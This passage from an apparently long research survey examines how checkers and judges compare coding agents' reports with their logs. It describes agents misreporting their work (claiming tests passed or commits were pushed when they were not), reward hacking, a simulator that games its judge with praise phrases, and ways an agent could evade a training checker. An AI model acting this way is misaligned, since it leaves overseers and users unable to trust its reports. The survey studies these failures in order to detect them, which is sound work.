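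Conformance checking can also use separate rules instead of a complete sequence. A response rule, one of the types Rehse and colleagues list, requires one activity to follow another. For example, the rule "Every source edit must have a later test run" could be used to find stale evidence. Elkoussy and Perez build on conformance checking, but they use rules to check an agent's log against a procedure set in advance, not against the agent's report.

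The parallel has limits. The steps in a process model come from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a language model would have to extract the steps from a report's prose and might do so wrongly. A report can also describe events out of order without being false. An alignment only matches events, so it cannot show whether a test could have detected the bug.

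## How much overclaiming the checks catch

Two studies have measured how well a language model finds false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports when it can compare them with the log. The detector built by Yang and colleagues caught 87% of such claims, while the judge tested by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caught 41%. Both studies took their reports from SWE-chat and scored the model against human verdicts. Neither required agents to cite log entries, so the results don't measure how much citations would help.

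### A detector that caught most false claims

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the conversation and tool records that came before it, but nothing from later in the session, such as a user's complaint or the agent's admission. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the records, looking for the four kinds of false claim the researchers found in admitted cases. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and a reason.

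The researchers tested it on the random sample of reports that they had labeled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and records with only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below are worked out from the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
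| Supported claims flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The saved code loaded more items only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but a model given the one-line request answered that the summary contained no clear false claims.

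The same model caught 132 more claims when it followed FaithDetector's procedure. The gain may come partly from the list of known error types and partly from having to judge each claim instead of answering an open question. Yang and colleagues did not test the two separately.

A reviewer may need only one correct flag to start doubting a report. Many of the reports with false or unsupported claims contained several, so if FaithDetector's misses were independent, it would flag at least one such claim in about 94% of the reports that had any. Its misses probably aren't independent, because one error in interpreting a task may cause it to miss several false claims about that task.

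Yang and colleagues also excluded from the scores any claims that the annotators could not resolve from the records. A detector in daily use would receive those claims too, and might pass or flag them for no good reason. The scores counted only alarms that matched a claim on the annotators' list, so an alarm about any other statement apparently did not affect the detector's score.

FaithDetector's error types and its test reports both come from SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues excluded their development sessions from the test, but the test sessions involved the same kinds of developers and coding tools. The detector may do worse on reports from a private company or from agents that don't write code. The researchers also warn that their annotations could share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores.

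### A judge that missed most of them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first used rules to match claims to log entries. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first entry whose target contained that name. Claims that the rules could not match went to a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, along with the candidate actions from the session. The rules settled 45.2% of the claims and the judge 52.8%.

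To test the judge, the researchers drew 99 of its claims from across its verdict categories. They then decided by hand, without seeing its verdicts, whether any action in the log supported each claim:

| Verdict by hand | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge caught 26 of the 63 unsupported claims, a recall of about 41%, and accepted the other 37. It agreed with the hand coding on 55 of the 99 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.185, and most of its errors favored the agent.

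Of its 33 flags, 26 were right, a precision of about 79%, the same as for the one-line request to GPT-6 Astra. But almost two-thirds of the claims in this sample were unsupported, so a flag was likely to be right even by chance. If about a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, the same error rates would give a precision of about 35%. That estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 99 claims partly by the judge's verdicts.

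The judge rated 35.3% of claims in the whole collection as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat that figure as a lower bound because the judge was so lenient, and they draw no conclusions from its verdicts on the collection.

### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in at least four ways that could affect the results:

| | FaithDetector | The failed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 flagship | Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model |
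| Evidence | The conversation and tool records before the report | Candidate actions from the session |
| Claims | All claims in the sampled reports that annotators could resolve | Claims that the matching rules could not place |
| Standard for a bad claim | Contrary evidence, or a statement that goes beyond the records | No action in the log supports it |

The model is the most obvious explanation, since GPT-6 Astra is newer and much more capable. But it can't fully explain FaithDetector's score, because the same model caught only 60% of the claims when given the one-line request.

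Access to the log could matter because an action's name may not show its result. In the linter case, a judge told only that the linter had run would have had little reason to reject "All clean".

The judge's task was probably harder because of the claims it was given. The rules had already dealt with many claims that named a file or command, so the claims left for the judge were more often vague.

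Differences in annotation may also have affected the results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports that said "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests" when the log showed only a few edits and a commit, with nothing in the session to check the number against. They counted such claims as unsupported. Yang and colleagues might have labeled some of them unresolved and left them out of the test.

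Nobody has tested any of these explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to give both models the same claims, evidence and labels, then change one condition at a time.

*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers by checking their claims, partly by running the authors' code. The system normally uses fixed rules to turn its assessments of the evidence into a verdict. In one experiment, a language model assigned the verdicts instead, using the same claims and assessments. The rate of false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of known problems that the system found fell from 76.4% to 71.3%. A checker's results can therefore depend on how the verdict is decided, even when the evidence stays the same.

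### Judges misled by confident language

Leniency could come partly from the agent's own words. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", where an agent says it has completed a task but the system's final state shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks the final state. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani classified the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording and found 616 clear false successes. People who checked 200 failed runs by hand agreed with these labels 91.5% of the time.

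Five language models then judged whether the agent had completed its task. Advani scored them with AUROC, which is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions Advani tried. The best results all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

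| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 |
| The whole run, with a checklist | 0.576 |
| The whole run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| Only the user's requests and the tool outputs | 0.605 |
| The whole run and the full task specification | 0.632 |
| The run without the agent's closing message | 0.640 |

Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. In three of the models, the average suspicion score was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for failed runs with confident wording than for failed runs where the agent admitted the problem. An ideal judge would have given both kinds of run a high score.

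Confident language explains only part of the judges' errors. Removing the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08 each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.605 when it saw none of the agent's words. The judges evidently also had trouble telling from the tool outputs whether the task was complete.

A second test, on the AppWorld benchmark, is harder to interpret. The judges read only lists of API calls (requests to other programs), and the best AUROC was 0.537. But Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false claims of success from admitted failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge that answered correctly every time would have scored 0.5, the same as guessing.

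Advani also trained a simple classifier on patterns in the wording of tau2-bench runs. On tasks held out from training, its AUROC was about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, with a precision of 50%. The best judge found 13% of them, with a precision of 58%.

These figures exaggerate the classifier's advantage, because they seem to come from sets with very different shares of false successes. The share in each set follows from its figures:

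share of false successes = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

This gives a false-success rate of about 7% for the classifier's set and 45% for the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and it still clearly favors the classifier.

The classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. When Advani rewrote admitted failures in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of both classifiers' and judges' verdicts changed. A reviewer also can't use word patterns to identify which claim is false or which log entry shows that it is.

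Advani asked for one verdict on a whole task and used models from 2024 and 2025, so the low scores don't show how well a current model would compare one claim with one log entry. They do suggest giving the judge each claim separately with its evidence, and leaving out the agent's closing message, as a precaution.

### Abridged and misleading logs

Even a good judge may fail if it sees only part of the log. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, first had seven models judge complete records of agents' runs. They then shortened the same records in three ways and checked how many correct verdicts survived:

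| What the shortened record did | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Combined several steps into one high-level action | 31.0% |
| Showed a subagent's answer but not its work | 30.9% |
| Replaced earlier history with a marker | 20.3% |

A lost verdict was either a wrong one or no verdict at all, and the balance depended on how the judge worked. These are the results when the record combined several steps into one:

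| How the judge worked | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Correct verdicts replaced by no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First identified its evidence and decided whether it was sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Did the same, then audited its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct judge lost the fewest verdicts but made the most errors. "Could not check" is usually better than a wrong verdict, because the reviewer at least knows to look at the claim. The three rows aren't strictly comparable, since each covers only the cases its judge got right with the full record. Auditing also made some judges much less accurate before any of the record was hidden.

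A fourth kind of judge could request the missing steps, but it still lost 25.0% of its correct verdicts. A checker therefore can't rely on the judge to detect every gap. It is safer to give the judge the steps a claim depends on at the start, such as a subagent's tool calls when the claim is about the subagent's work.

When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden material, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, while 5.2% of the verdicts that had survived got worse. In smaller experiments with two models, asking the judges again without restoring anything recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts, so some of the losses probably came from variation between runs. Restoring only the names and order of the actions recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring everything recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. A checker that stores only a list of actions would therefore lose much of the benefit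 of having a log.

The judges in this study assessed the quality and safety of agents' actions, not the claims in reports, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The markers also only hid information, while real summaries can add false information. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in Claude Code where a command timed out after printing part of its output, and the conversation summary recorded that output as a confirmed result. Later sessions relied on the summary without checking it. A judge that read the summary instead of the log would have accepted the same false results.

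The wording of a tool's output can cause errors even when the log is complete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents search results with misleading wording. Agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of their answers, depending on the type of error. With clearer wording, the rate fell to 8% for overclaims about the scope of a search, 0% for those about completeness and 20% for those about uncertain results.

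Better wording hardly helped with a fourth type of error. Users asked for the ID of a scan, but the output contained only a document ID and a link. Agents still overclaimed in 94% of those answers. A program would find the document ID in the log and accept it as genuine, so it would also have to check that the ID was the kind the user wanted.

### Catch rates by type of claim

Neither of the two studies of coding agents' reports gives separate catch rates for different types of claim. Yang and colleagues report a single recall figure for their eleven subtypes combined. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that most of the unsupported claims they found by hand were about outcomes, such as passing tests, but they don't say which types of claim the judge was most likely to accept.

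Other experiments give a partial picture. *Beyond the Text* (2026), for example, describes a system that checks whether the claims in papers written by agents match the accompanying code. The system had a recall of 82.14% and an F1 score of 68.66%, which implies a precision of about 59%.

| What the check looked for | Method | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of passing tests before any test had run | Ghosh's program for comparing claims with test runs | 1 of 5, then 5 of 5 after repairs |
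| Invented or misused values in materials simulations | Three judges that read tool results | 76 to 82 of 83, depending on the model |
| Papers whose claims don't match their code | The system in *Beyond the Text* | 82% |
| False or unsupported claims of all kinds in coding reports | FaithDetector | 421 of 484 |
| Unsupported claims that rules could not place | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 of 63 |

The rates tend to be higher where the researchers could say exactly what evidence a claim needed. But the table also compares different models, and some tests were small or built by the people who built the check.

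OverclaimBench can't supply a rate for claims of having read every file, because Smyth and colleagues did not measure how often their judge's verdicts matched a person's.

### False alarms when few claims are false

FaithDetector's 91% precision depends on how common false claims are. About 20% of the claims in its test were false or unsupported. If agents become more accurate, or a team uses them for easier work, there will be fewer false claims, but the detector will still wrongly flag some true ones, so its precision will fall.

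Let *p* be the share of claims that are false or unsupported, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, which is the share of supported claims that it flags. Then:

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For FaithDetector, *r* is 0.870 and *f* is 42 ÷ 1,872, or about 0.022. For the one-line request, *r* is 0.597 and *f* is about 0.042. If these rates stayed the same, precision would change as follows:

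| Share of claims that are false or unsupported | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5%, as in the test | 91% | 79% |
| 10% | 81% | 61% |
| 5% | 67% | 43% |
| 2% | 44% | 23% |
| 1% | 28% | 13% |

At 2%, more than half of FaithDetector's flags would be false alarms. A reviewer might still find the flags useful if each came with the relevant log entry and took only a few seconds to dismiss, but they would be a poor basis for automatically rejecting an agent's work.

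False alarms also add up within a report. The reports in the test had about six scored claims each. If errors are independent, the probability that a completely true report of six claims gets at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.978⁶ ≈ 0.13

A true report of 20 claims has about a 36% chance of raising at least one false alarm. In the actual test, FaithDetector raised 42 false alarms on 409 reports, or about one per ten.

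### Losses from one step to the next

A checker that works in separate steps can lose a false claim at any of them. It may fail to extract the claim, fail to find the log entry that exposes it, or find the entry and misjudge it. Suppose that a checker extracts 90% of claims, finds the decisive entry for 85% of the false claims it extracted, and correctly judges 90% of those. These figures are only illustrative. The share of false claims that it catches is:

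0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

The checker misses almost a third of the false claims, even though no single step loses more than 15% of those that reach it. Improving the judge from 90% to 100% would raise the share caught only to about 77%, because the other false claims never reach the judge.

Multiplying the rates works only if each rate applies to the claims that survived the previous step. If each step was measured on a fresh set of claims, the product could be too low, because the same vague claims may fail at every step. FaithDetector's 87% recall should not be multiplied by the other rates, because FaithDetector finds the claims, searches the records and gives the verdicts itself. Its recall already includes the losses at all three steps, at least for the claims on the annotators' list.

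Poor search can cause a checker to accept false claims, which lowers recall, and to reject true ones, which raises the number of false alarms. In the invented login example, a checker that missed the edit in E5 would accept "all 44 authentication tests pass", although the result was out of date. A checker that missed E3 might reject "edited `auth/session.py`", which is true.

To see the combined effect, take 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. Suppose also that the search misses the supporting entry for 5% of the true claims, that the judge flags all of those, and that it flags the other true claims at FaithDetector's rate. The numbers are again illustrative:

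| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| In the reports | 200 | 9,800 |
| Extracted | 180 | 8,820 |
| Decisive or supporting entry found | 153 | 8,379 |
| Flagged | 138 | 629 |

Of the 767 flags, only 138 would be correct, a precision of about 18%. Most of the false alarms, 441 of the 629, would come from the search rather than the judge's reasoning. A checker could avoid many of them by marking a claim "no evidence found" instead of "false", and by searching again before it shows the claim to a reviewer.

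### Whether mandatory citations reduce overclaiming

No study appears to have given agents the same tasks and compared reports that had to cite the log with reports that didn't. Yu and colleagues, for example, tested different training rewards to vary how the model learned to write its citation records, but every version wrote them. The design's main expected benefit, that agents will make fewer false claims if they have to cite evidence, is therefore still untested.

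Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, come closest. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Six models saw the request and the failure, then wrote a response under one of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | False claims of success | Invented details | Useful responses |
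|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The required fields worked better than a general request for honesty, and the results varied less across models. With the general request, the rate of false success claims ranged from 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. No model exceeded 2% with the required fields.

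However, the model could fill in the evidence field in its own words, without citing the log, and no program checked what it wrote. The improvement may not have come from the evidence field at all, because the instructions for the four fields also differed from the others in wording and rules. For instance, a separate limitations field gives the model an obvious place to report a failure.

Every task in the experiment was impossible to complete as requested, so a model that always reported failure would have made no false claims of success. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need tasks with working tools to find out whether the fields make agents deny real successes. Most tasks were also single steps with the failure in plain view, whereas an agent at the end of a long session may have to recall a failure from hundreds of entries earlier. The scorers could often recognize the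 four-field format, and the researchers did not measure how often scorers agreed with each other.

Enforcing a requirement for evidence may matter more than telling agents to give it. In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested agents that review records, such as reports of software vulnerabilities, against an organization's requirements. Before the review starts, their system fixes which combinations of checks are enough for each possible conclusion. A separate program records the result of every check and rejects any conclusion that the results don't justify.

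On 480 tasks, an agent that was only shown the requirements reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time. With the program in control, the rate was zero by design, because the program writes the final answer from fixed templates and includes only conclusions that the checks justify.

When the system only refused unjustified conclusions, the average score for justified conclusions was only 30.1 out of 100, because agents often settled for a weak conclusion or stopped too early. The average rose to 45.5 when the system also listed the checks that could still justify a stronger conclusion, and to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks, when the system ran the remaining checks itself.

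*REPORT-OPS* (2026) applies a similar idea to reports on the operation of large computing systems. Fixed rules that withheld claims without evidence substantially increased the share of supported claims. But most of the improvement in overall report quality came from planning the report around the available sources.

These systems work because someone can list in advance the possible conclusions and the evidence for each. A coding team could do the same for a few standard claims, such as "pushed to the remote" or "all tests pass on the final code", but not for every sentence an agent might write about a new bug.

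A direct test of mandatory citations would need both tasks that agents can complete and tasks they can't. It would also need to count true claims, false claims, and omissions, because an agent can satisfy a citation rule by claiming less.

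## Using the results to correct reports, train agents and inform reviewers

Once a checker flags a claim, a system can correct the report before anyone reads it. Developers can also use the flags to train the agent, or show them to the person who decides whether to accept the work. Most of these uses are still proposals, but early evidence suggests where they could go wrong.

### Repairing a flagged claim

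Two claims in the invented login example need different repairs. C2, "all 44 authentication tests pass", relies on a test run that came before the agent's last three edits. C4, "pushed to the remote", is false, because E10 shows a commit that the agent never pushed. A system has four ways to deal with each:

| Repair | C2: "all 44 authentication tests pass" | C4: "pushed to the remote" |
|---|---|---|
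| Delete the claim | The report no longer mentions the tests | The report no longer mentions a push |
| Weaken it to what the log shows | "All 44 authentication tests passed before the last three edits. I have not run them since." | "Committed the changes locally. Not yet pushed." |
| Send it back to the agent | The agent reruns the tests or rewrites the claim | The agent pushes the commit or withdraws the claim |
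| Run the missing check | The system runs the tests on the final code | The system looks up which commits the remote has |

Deleting a claim takes little work and leaves the rest of the report unchanged, but it replaces an overclaim with an omission. If the user had asked for a push, they could not tell from the shortened report that the commit was still only in the local copy.

Weakening a claim keeps the real progress in the report and shows the reader what remains to be done. The rewritten sentence needs its own check, since the model that rewrites it can make a new mistake. If the claim was flagged by mistake, weakening it makes a true claim sound doubtful. Yang and colleagues recommend that a correction identify which earlier claim it changes and preserve whatever the evidence supports. It should also tell the reader what is left to do and which record would show that it has been done.

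A correction also has to reach every copy of the claim. The agent that miscounted pending tasks, reporting 14 when there were 10, had saved the wrong number in a status file and had to correct the file through a pull request. Otherwise, an agent resuming the work later could have relied on the old number.

**Sending the claim back** lets the agent finish the work as well as fix the sentence. The agent needs the relevant log entry and the reason for the flag. Without them, it may just reword the claim until it passes. For example, it might replace C2 with "authentication is well tested", which is harder to check and no more accurate.

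The agent may also act too quickly. If it responds to C4 by pushing the commit, it publishes code it hasn't tested since the last edits. It should deal with C2 first, and push only if the user wanted a push. Any new action can make other claims out of date, so the checker then has to compare the whole report with the log again.

Running the missing check gives the recipient the most information. If the tests pass again, the harness records the result as a new entry, E11, which the report can cite for C2. If they fail, the check has found a bug as well as an unsupported sentence. For C4, looking up the remote's commits would also reveal any push missing from the log.

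However, a new check shows only how things are now. A pass in E11 supports the claim "all 44 authentication tests pass", but it wouldn't make "I ran the tests after my last edit" true. Running a check can also have side effects, such as writing to a shared database.

### A verifier that runs its own checks

Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system that Sun and colleagues built to list the conditions behind each claim, also runs the missing checks and returns the evidence.

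Separate model calls extract the claims, set the conditions, challenge them, propose checks, run the checks and review the results. They exchange structured records instead of sharing a conversation. An ordinary program then combines the results, so no model can award a passing verdict by itself. The final outcome receives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required condition held, on conclusive evidence that went beyond the log |
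| Supported | Every required condition held, but some of the evidence was limited |
| Partial | Every check that could run succeeded, but at least one could not run |
| Unverified | A check broke down, or the log was the only evidence |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence showed that a required condition was false |

The 36 tasks on which the system beat a scoring method by 30 to 24 are part of a larger test that used 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 command-line tasks. The researchers replayed each run's commands in a copy of the task's software environment to recreate the finished files.

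Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 for the system and 74 for the scoring method, which used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to score the transcripts. The other 53 tasks could not distinguish the two, because their five runs had all succeeded or all failed. The comparison may overstate the system's advantage, because the scoring method's best published version, which used a different model, reached about 78. Counting ties also favors a system with few verdicts, which is more likely to rank several runs equally.

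Sun and colleagues also had an agent submit claims to the verifier during its work. When the verifier refuted a claim, it returned a counterexample. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, an agent that tried to finish without a certificate from the verifier had to keep working, up to three times for each final claim.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
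| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

In one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too small a difference for a numerical check to detect. The verifier showed by analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

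Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it, attempting each task once in each condition. The work took about ten times as long with the verifier. Sun and colleagues did not test an agent that had the same extra time and computing power but no verifier, so some of the gain may have come from trying for longer. They measured whether the agent solved the tasks, not whether its reports became more accurate.

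A new check does little good if it relies on the agent's own output. In one task, an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. When the verifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, it used the agent's recorded ranking as evidence and approved the result. When it ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, it confirmed only what the log reported and gave the verdict "partial".

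The stronger model did not fix every error. Both models approved a database recovery based on the database that the agent itself had repaired. Rerunning the tests in the login example would have a similar weakness if the agent had edited the tests. Both models also rejected a successful video program because it imported `sys`, a standard Python module, when the task had named only three other libraries.

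### The cost of checking and the cost of finding out late

Each Terminal-Bench run took about three minutes and cost about $0.02, but verifying it took tens of minutes. The scoring method needed only about five comparisons per task, each lasting a few seconds.

Finding a false claim late also takes time. Yang and colleagues traced what happened next in 286 of their admitted cases. They measured the work that went into investigating the claim, correcting the report and finishing or repairing the task:

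| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Model responses | 36.67 | 22 | 85.8 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded response and execution time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The time excludes periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so it doesn't measure human effort. It also includes some work that would have been necessary even if the report had been honest. For example, the agent that pushed to the wrong repository would still have had to push to the right one.

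Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% after excluding the messages that first challenged a claim. Some users may have been reacting to broken software rather than to the report.

These figures allow a rough comparison. About 37% of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained a false or unsupported claim. If each of those reports led to the average follow-up, the expected cost per report would be:

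0.3724 × 12.71 ≈ 4.7 minutes

A check that takes tens of minutes would use more agent time than it saves. But this estimate excludes the user's time and false claims that nobody notices until they cause damage. A false claim that a security fix is live could do far more harm than a loss of 12.71 minutes.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely, not only when something looks wrong. A team could apply rules and a judge to every report, rerun the tests before merging code, and reserve full verification for the riskiest changes.

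### Training agents on the verdicts

Correcting a report helps only its readers, but training could make an agent's later reports more accurate. If training rewards only finished work, an agent earns no reward for reporting that its work is unfinished. Rewarding supported claims could change that, much as Yu and colleagues used rewards to train a model to attach better citations to its answers.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring reports separately, so that an agent could earn credit for accurately reporting a failure. They also want the feedback to name the false claim, explain the discrepancy and identify the record that resolves it. A single low score would give the agent much less information about what to change.

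Tests of the finished work can't replace a score for the report, because tests can miss errors. In a case from Sun and colleagues, an agent had to write a fast program for finding the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a matrix, and every answer had to meet a stated condition. The benchmark gave the program full marks, but its correctness tests used only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer failed the condition.

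The agent's own stress test had revealed a failure of the same kind, yet the agent delivered the faulty code. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The failure came from rounding error on a matrix that mixed enormous and tiny numbers, so the agent may just have considered it unimportant. Either way, a reward based on the benchmark would have taught the agent that it could ignore a failure in its own log.

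Rewarding supported claims creates a different risk, because an agent can learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more honest. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for every claim that passes and takes away *k* points for every claim that the checker flags. If the checker catches a share *r* of false claims, the average value of a false claim is:

(1 − *r*) − *rk*

Suppose a checker catches a fraction *r* of false claims, and the penalty for a caught claim is *k* times the reward for an uncaught one. Making false claims then lowers an agent's expected reward only if *k* is greater than (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. FaithDetector caught 421 of 484 false or unsupported claims, so its threshold is about 0.15. The judge tested by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caught 26 of 63, so its threshold is about 1.42.

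A larger penalty may not solve the problem, because *r* is an average over the claims that agents made before the training, and training would favor whichever false claims pass the check. If the checker never flags a particular kind of false claim, *r* is zero for that kind, and no penalty will discourage it. A large penalty would also make it risky for the agent to state anything that is true but hard to prove, so it might report less.

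*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related case in which a model learned to exploit a judge. The model simulates the environments that agents work in by predicting what a tool would return after an agent's action. During training, a judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. The simulator learned to raise its scores without becoming more accurate, by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

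The developers made three changes:

- They based part of the reward on a program that checked whether some predictions were correct, because praise could not influence it.
- They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so that praise there earned nothing.
- They separated the prediction from the model's reasoning, so that the judge never read the reasoning.

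*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes these solutions as effective, but the reward combined the judge's score with the program's result in a ratio of 9 to 1. If those are weights, praise that raised the judge's average rating from 3 to 4 would add 4.5 points, while failing the program's check would subtract only 2.5. For agents' reports, it would be safer to give no credit to a claim that cites a nonexistent entry, however highly the judge rates it.

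The simulator was not reporting on its own work, so the case doesn't show how often an agent would learn to do the same. Unlike the simulator, an agent can also create new evidence. It could write a test that always passes, run it, and accurately cite the result. A system that checked only whether the cited entry contained a pass would reward this.

Developers could watch for such behavior by using a second checker, or a group of human reviewers, whose verdicts never affect training. If the training checker's scores rise while the independent scores don't, the agent has probably learned to exploit the training checker. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They also note that nobody has tested whether such feedback makes reports more accurate without reducing progress on the task.

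### How reviewers decide what to trust

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents in their jobs. Most never actively watched an agent work, but reviewed the result afterwards. To save time, they skimmed the agent's summary or spot-checked the parts that seemed important.

Some reviewers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it did. This is risky because agents often abandon planned steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, so a stale claim like C2 could lead them to skip the code review.

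Reviewing was also harder when developers lacked the relevant knowledge. One said they usually had to trust the model when it used a library they didn't know. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the participants worked at the researchers' own company. Participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, so developers who take the same shortcuts in longer sessions could miss more.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every fix they requested from an agent, because the agent might have changed other parts too. Repairing a flagged claim can create the same burden. An interface could reduce it by showing which claims and files have changed since the last review.

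Better access to the log doesn't necessarily help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's existing interface, which lists its actions along with summaries and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only half of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log message that it had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

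The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and a short explanation with citations linking to annotated screenshots. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave an acceptable verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design was used with different tasks, so these figures don't establish that one is better than another.

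Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent had shown evidence for it. One wrote that they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Another objected that an agent's citations made it hard to consider sources outside the path the agent had taken. Participants consulted the agent's full record twice with the citation design and eight times with the specification.

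For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most useful features in a new interface. It marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X, and linked it to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are worked out from the published averages:

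| Result | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.92%) | 37 of 48 (77.08%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

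The new interface did not reduce the number of wrong answers that participants accepted. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, and they became more confident in their mistakes. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Participants could also use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

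The check marks in this study were based on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green check mark even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. A checker that compares claims with tool results should make fewer such mistakes, but its incorrect check marks could reassure reviewers just as much.

Neither research team gave people deliberately irrelevant citations or measured how often they opened each link, so it is unclear how much of a citation's effect on trust comes from the evidence and how much from its mere presence. In the third study, most participants never used the short summary in the citation format.

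### Showing what a missing flag means

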